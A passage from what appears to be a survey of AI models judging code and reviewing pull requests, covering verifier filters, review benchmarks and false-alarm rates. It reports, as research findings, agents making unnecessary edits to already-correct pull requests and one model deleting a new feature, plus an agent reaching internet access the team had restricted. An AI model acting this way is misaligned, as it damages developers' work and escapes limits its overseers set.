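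A judge that chooses well can still be a poor source of rewards. Two early versions of the model improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the researchers used the two versions' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. A judge choosing a patch only has to rank a correct one first, but a reward has to be sensible for every attempt, including failures. The version that worked more often scored successful attempts above failed ones, and its scores matched the real success rates more closely. With the final model's scores, reinforcement learning gave a success rate 3 points higher than with test results alone.

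Records of an agent's work can show whether it checked the right thing. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. Gemini scored the successful attempt higher in up to 78.3% of pairs. One task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. The failed agent never made this comparison on the real database, and Gemini detected the omission.

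### Making the judge prove its objection

A judge can be more convincing if it has to supply something a computer can run. If it objects that the mutant returns 0 when the answer should be 1, running the function confirms that it returns 0, but only the specification can confirm that the answer should be 1. Running the program was enough to refute the supposed OpenSSL flaw because the agents had mispredicted what the program would do. But running code can't show which value a merged dictionary should keep when the description doesn't specify one.

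Researchers have found several substitutes for a known right answer. Allamanis and Yin mostly used a reference solution. When they had only a model's own attempts, they grouped those that behaved alike and chose from the largest group, which improved the success rate by about 10%. This fails if most of the attempts share the same mistake. Yu and colleagues had three models vote on whether each altered patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. GPT-5 then loosened tests that had rejected a patch voted equivalent, and added tests where a patch voted different had passed. People still found overly strict tests in 53 tasks afterwards.

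Jin and Chen used the judge's own repair. To reduce the false rejections under their longest prompt, which also asks for a corrected program, they added a filter that works as follows:

1. If the judge accepts the program, the verdict stands.
2. If the judge rejects it and supplies a fix, GPT-4o writes extra tests based on the task description and its examples.
3. A computer runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and the extra tests.
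4. The results determine whether the rejection stands.

The examples in this table apply the filter to the counting function:

| Original | Fix | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Accept the original | The judge replaces the binary-search version with the plain one |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original | The judge changes a correct `<=` to `<` |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection | The judge repairs the mutant |
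| Fails | Fails | Judge again | An extra test wrongly expects the function to leave out `hi` |

In the last case, the filter goes back to using only the benchmark's tests, and the judge reconsiders after seeing which tests failed. The judge gets up to two more rounds, and if those don't resolve the case, the original rejection stands.

The filter greatly reduced false rejections for all five judges. Each cell below gives the rate before and after:

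| Judge | False rejection, HumanEval | False acceptance, HumanEval | False rejection, MBPP | False acceptance, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 88.7% → 40.0% | 0.0% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 61.2% → 27.2% | 5.3% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 7.8% → 6.4% | 30.1% → 10.2% | 11.1% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 4.9% → 6.1% | 90.8% → 23.6% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
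| Mistral Small | 50.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 5.5% | 74.1% → 43.5% | 4.3% → 4.7% |

False acceptances rose slightly for most judges, because the filter sometimes overturned a correct rejection. The filter can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, so Gemini's lower false acceptance rates must have another cause, such as variation between runs.

Weak tests make the filter too lenient. If no test list contains a number equal to `hi`, the mutant and its repair produce the same outputs, and the filter accepts the mutant even though the judge found the bug. Jin and Chen saw the clearest signs of this on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow. False acceptance there rose by 2.5 percentage points, or one more buggy program, for four of the five judges.

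A bad extra test can make the filter keep a false rejection. Suppose GPT-4o adds a test with `lo` above `hi` and expects 0. The binary-search version fails the test and the plain version passes, so the filter keeps the judge's rejection of a correct program. Bad tests like this may explain many of the remaining false rejections, since the benchmarks' standard solutions should pass the benchmarks' own tests.

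The experiment also let the filter use the benchmark's trusted tests, which many reviewers don't have. Accepting every program that passed those tests should have produced almost no false rejections, even without a judge. The results therefore don't show how well the filter would work on code without trusted tests, where a judge is most needed. Running the filter with only GPT-4o's tests would help show this.

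A stricter rule would ignore any objection unless the judge supplied an input that made the program fail. If the expected answers were right, this would eliminate false rejections, but it would also discard correct objections made without such an input. On the faulty programs in Deng and colleagues' data that had passed a contest site's tests, the stricter rule would have raised GPT-5.5's false acceptance rate from about 10% to 23%. The rule also requires running the code, which agents reviewing pull requests rarely do.

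## How well do reviewers do on whole pull requests?

In an October 2026 study of real bugs in open-source projects, the best agent found 72% of them within its first five comments, while a model five months older found 48%. Reviewers of whole pull requests also comment on a lot of code that needs no change. Few studies measure how often they do this, although when most incoming code is correct, the rate of such comments largely determines whether a warning is worth reading.

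### What a pull request adds

A judge of a single function knows where to look. In a pull request, the reviewer has to find the faulty place among changes to many files, and the cause may lie in code that the author didn't touch. Suppose a pull request adds a price search to a shop's website, including this line:

```python
n = unusual(prices, form.low, form.high)
```

Here `unusual` is the binary-search counting function from the first section. Its specification rules out a `lo` above `hi`, but a customer who types the two limits in the wrong order can get a negative count. The function is in another file that the pull request doesn't change, so a reviewer who reads only the diff (the changed lines) sees an ordinary call.

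The reviewer also has to decide what deserves a comment. A review is usually a list of comments with no single verdict, so researchers count different things:

- **Detection rate** = known bugs that a comment identifies ÷ all known bugs
- **Precision** = comments that identify a real problem ÷ all comments

Giving a model more of the surrounding code doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test with 350 pull requests, reports that adding the raw text of whole files made models worse at finding problems that depended on context. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,269 review tasks with several rounds of comments and revisions. It found that models did worse as the rounds went on, partly because they confused faults the code's author had already fixed with new ones.

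### Tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. As mentioned earlier, people found half of the open-source bugs only after the change had become part of the project. The team traced these from their later fixes back to their origin in four steps:

1. Take the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
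2. Look up which earlier change last touched each line, using a standard tool called `git blame`.
3. Choose the pull request responsible for the largest share of those lines.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.8 check that the lines really caused the bug, since the last person to touch a line may only have tidied it.

This produced 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects in five languages. The team made another 800 from two private code bases at a large company. When they checked 40 of the bugs by hand, 37 were real and detectable from the available material.

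Each agent received the project as it was before the change, the diff, and the pull request's title and description. Nobody told it that there was a bug. It listed its findings, starting with the most severe, and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, their votes agreed closely with human labels.

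These are the open-source results, averaged over the two halves:

| Model | Findings per review | Bug caught by the first finding | Bug caught by the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42.3% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 38.8% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 36.6% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 29.9% | 44.1% |

Claude Opus 5 found the known bug more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Its lead was 24 percentage points when the first five findings were counted, but only 6 points when only the first was counted. It wrote nearly three times as many findings, so much of its lead comes from bugs it listed after the first finding. A developer who reads all five findings benefits from this but also has to check the ones that don't match the known bug.

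CRBugBench can't show how many of those other findings are false. Every task contains a bug, and the benchmark measures only how often reviewers detect it. A finding that doesn't match that bug may be another real problem or a false alarm. This also limits the team's advice on prompts. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review raised its detection rate by 5.3 points at about the same cost, but also added 1.5 findings per review, which may or may not be real. Merging five separate reviews raised the detection rate by 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost.

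Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the private code. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Memorization may explain some of the rest, because models could have seen the open-source projects in training but not the private code.

### Which bugs the agents missed

Yang and colleagues also compared the odds of catching different kinds of bug (catches divided by misses), holding constant the other features they measured. The odds were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff as for bugs that require outside knowledge. If an agent catches half of the bugs that require outside knowledge, it would catch about 72% of the visible ones. The odds were 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for less severe ones.

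Agents did worse on large pull requests and on those that mixed several kinds of files, such as source code, tests and settings. When the pull request was a bug fix, their odds of catching a new bug in it were about half those for a new feature. The researchers suggest that the agents focused more on whether the fix worked than on what else it broke. The programming language and the size of the whole project made no clear difference.

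The agents had more trouble recognizing the bug than finding the file that contained it. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

Some agents trusted what the pull request's author had written. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. In experiments described earlier, models adopted a mistake from the code they were given, and these cases show the same thing happening in real projects.

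Running the code could expose such mistakes, but agents rarely did so. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Across all the models, reading and searching took up about three quarters of the turns. Running code helped Claude Opus 5 find a few bugs that others missed. In a task from yt-dlp, a video downloader, the model fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code, which found video IDs on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

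That example also shows that the agent could reach at least part of the internet, although the team had restricted its access. An agent with internet access could look up the later fix, but an AI-assisted audit of the runs found no cheating.

### Counting the other comments

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured the detection rate and the share of comments that were useful. The team used `git blame` to trace problems in SWE-bench back to the pull requests that had introduced them. They dropped problems that Claude Opus 4.5 judged impossible to catch in review and those they traced to more than one pull request. This left 174 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

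Three models classified each comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. The usefulness rate is the share of comments classified as hits or valid suggestions. The table shows four reviewers that criticized and revised their own reviews before submitting them. None could run code or search the project.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found (average) | Useful, by GPT-5.4's count | Useful, by Claude Sonnet 4.5's count | Useful, by DeepSeek V4 Flash's count |
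|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33.7% | 97.5% | 78.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.0% | 99.4% | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6% | 92.0% | 75.2% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.4% | 86.8% | 63.0% | 33.7% |

The usefulness rate depends heavily on which model labels the comments. GPT-5.4 labelled almost none of GPT-5 mini's comments as noise, while DeepSeek labelled more than half of them that way. The scoring prompt also favoured leniency by reserving "noise" for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful. Three human experts also disagreed when they labelled 60 comments, with each pair giving the same label only 48% to 75% of the time.

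A reviewer can have a high usefulness rate and still miss the important bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, averaged 78.0% on usefulness but found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

This test and CRBugBench may be about equally hard, even though the best detection rate here is less than half of Claude Opus 5's on CRBugBench. GPT-5 mini, which was tested on both, found 33.7% of the bugs here and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people had discovered only after the change was merged, which are the most similar kind. The higher top score on CRBugBench is therefore probably due in large part to stronger models and to the inclusion of bugs that human reviewers had caught. One model's results aren't enough to confirm this, especially since it had tools in only one of the tests.

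### Pull requests that needed no changes

Neither benchmark includes clean pull requests. For *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 500 pull requests that had needed substantive changes and 500 that had not, all from 12 Python projects. They matched the two groups on features such as size, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by length. They also removed pull requests that later fixes had linked to a bug, and had people check the rest. They counted any comment on a clean pull request as a false alarm.

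The best of the seven review methods, PR-Review, averaged 1.32 comments per pull request with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 1.10 of these matched nothing in the answer key, so its precision was 17%. The published breakdown implies that it made almost as many comments on the 500 clean pull requests (about 650) as on the 500 that needed changes (about 670).

Precision was about 33% when only the pull requests that needed changes were counted, so adding an equal number of clean ones cut it in half. The false rejection rate can't be calculated from these figures, because one pull request can receive several comments. The results are also limited to models from 2025. GPT-5, one of the newest, found 65% of the problems that affected what the software does, but only 15% of its comments about such problems matched one.

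To find the causes of false alarms, the researchers read 100 of PR-Review's unmatched comments about the software's behaviour:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Ignored the surrounding code | 48% |
| Treated a large change as a risk in itself | 17% |
| Too vague to act on | 16% |
| Didn't know the project's or field's conventions | 13% |
| Other causes | 6% |

In one case from the astronomy library Astropy, the reviewer warned that unpacking a variable might crash, although the same change had set the variable to a type that unpacks safely. In another, it objected to `S.true`, the normal way to write a true value in the mathematics library SymPy. There is little other direct evidence that models reject correct code for following a project's own conventions.

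SWR-Bench's precision figures are probably too low, because a valid comment counts as false if no human reviewer made the same point. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) examined an answer key for 50 other pull requests. Experts had already extended the key, but it still lacked 41 concerns that at least three review tools had raised. When experts directly judged 150 comments from review bots, they found that 60.7% identified real issues. That is far above the 17% on SWR-Bench, although the tools were different and newer.

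### Issues planted in real pull requests

The main planted-bug test at this scale comes from Qodo, a company that sells an AI code reviewer. *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes how the company planted 580 issues in 100 pull requests that projects had already accepted. It chose pull requests with no immediate follow-up fix, so the original code was probably sound.

Qodo wrote down each project's coding rules, then had a language model break some of them without changing what the code did. Next it added one to three functional bugs per pull request, such as logical errors, missed edge cases and resources the program never releases. People checked the issues. A reviewer's comment counted as a hit only if it described the issue correctly and pointed to the right place.

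Each pull request has at most three functional bugs, so no more than about 300 of the 580 issues can be bugs in the sense used here. Most or all of the others are broken coding rules, which a judge of correctness should ignore. The overall score is therefore weaker evidence about catching subtle bugs than a score on 580 functional bugs would be.

Qodo's own product came first among eight, with an F1 score of 60.1%. A reviewer could get about this score if it found 60% of the issues and 60% of its comments were correct, or if it found 50% of the issues and 75% of its comments were correct. Qodo reports that several rivals were highly precise but found few of the issues.

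All eight products reviewed the same pull requests with their default settings, and Qodo published the reviews, so outsiders can check the scoring. But Qodo also chose the projects, the mix of issues and the scoring rules, and it markets its reviewer partly on enforcing an organization's coding standards. Zhang and colleagues note that every vendor that publishes a benchmark of this kind wins it. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* acknowledges that vendors often win their own tests and that planted issues may not match the mistakes developers make. As with the circuit bugs described earlier, natural bugs may be harder to spot than planted ones.

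The pull requests also averaged nearly six planted issues each. A comment is much more likely to match a real problem in such code than in ordinary code, so precision in this test is a poor guide to precision in everyday use.

### When most of the code is correct

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 100 are buggy. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 3% flags 97 of the buggy changes. If its false rejection rate is 15%, it also flags 135 of the 900 correct ones, so 97 of its 232 flags (42%) are right. If its false rejection rate is 2%, it flags 18 correct changes, and 84% of its flags are right.

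| Buggy changes in 1,000 | False acceptance | False rejection | Buggy changes flagged | Correct changes flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15% | 97 | 135 | 42% |
| 100 | 0% | 15% | 100 | 135 | 43% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% | 97 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 3% | 15% | 485 | 75 | 87% |

Even if the first judge caught every bug, its flags would hardly be more reliable, because almost all of its errors are on correct code. The last row shows the same judge on a benchmark where half the programs are buggy. There, 87% of its flags are right, so a team that relied on this figure would expect too much of the judge in everyday use. Both false rejection rates in the table are within the range of Mahmud's judges.

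The judge's acceptances are much more reliable than its flags. In the first row, it accepts 768 changes, of which 3 (0.4%) are buggy, compared with 10% of all changes. Even a judge whose warnings are mostly wrong could therefore help a team decide which changes need less checking.

Current models can have the opposite weakness when they review changes to a real project. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but 55 were wrong, nearly all because they failed Yu and colleagues' stronger tests. The models could search the project and run tests before accepting or rejecting each patch, and an effort setting controlled how much work they did before deciding.

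The last column applies each reviewer's error rates to patches of which 16.7% are wrong, the share of Django patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones.

| Reviewer | Effort | False acceptance | False rejection | Rejections that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 67% | 6% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | 45% | 6% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | 49% | 9% | 54% |
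| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | 64% | 20% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | high | 51% | 11% | 46% |

Even at high effort, Opus accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. Using it as a reviewer at that setting would raise the share of correct patches among those going into the project from 83.3% to 91.2%. More effort reduced false acceptances for all three models. At low effort, Opus gave 18 of its 90 verdicts without visible reasoning, and all 18 were acceptances.

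These patches were hard to judge because they had already passed one set of tests. Some of the false acceptances may also have been reasonable. A model that compared the failing tests with the problem reports judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the report didn't require the behaviour being tested. The false rejection rates rest on only 35 correct patches. If Opus at high effort had rejected one more of them, the share of its rejections expected to be right would have fallen from 66% to 56%. The researchers also counted a few of Sonnet's and Haiku's wrongly formatted answers as rejections.

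Developers also reject many reviews from deployed reviewers as false alarms. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial product. The most common reason, in 43.3% of rejections (about a quarter of all reviews), was that the reported problem wasn't real. Another 23.7% of rejections concerned deliberate design choices. Developers can be wrong to dismiss a warning, so these figures measure disagreement as well as error.

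*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows how often agents act on their own false alarms. The agents were told to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. The instruction to fix the code may have suggested that something was wrong with it, as Jin and Chen's longest prompt may have done. When the agents worked with a separate automated checker, which found nothing to fix, they did not change the code in any of the 75 runs.
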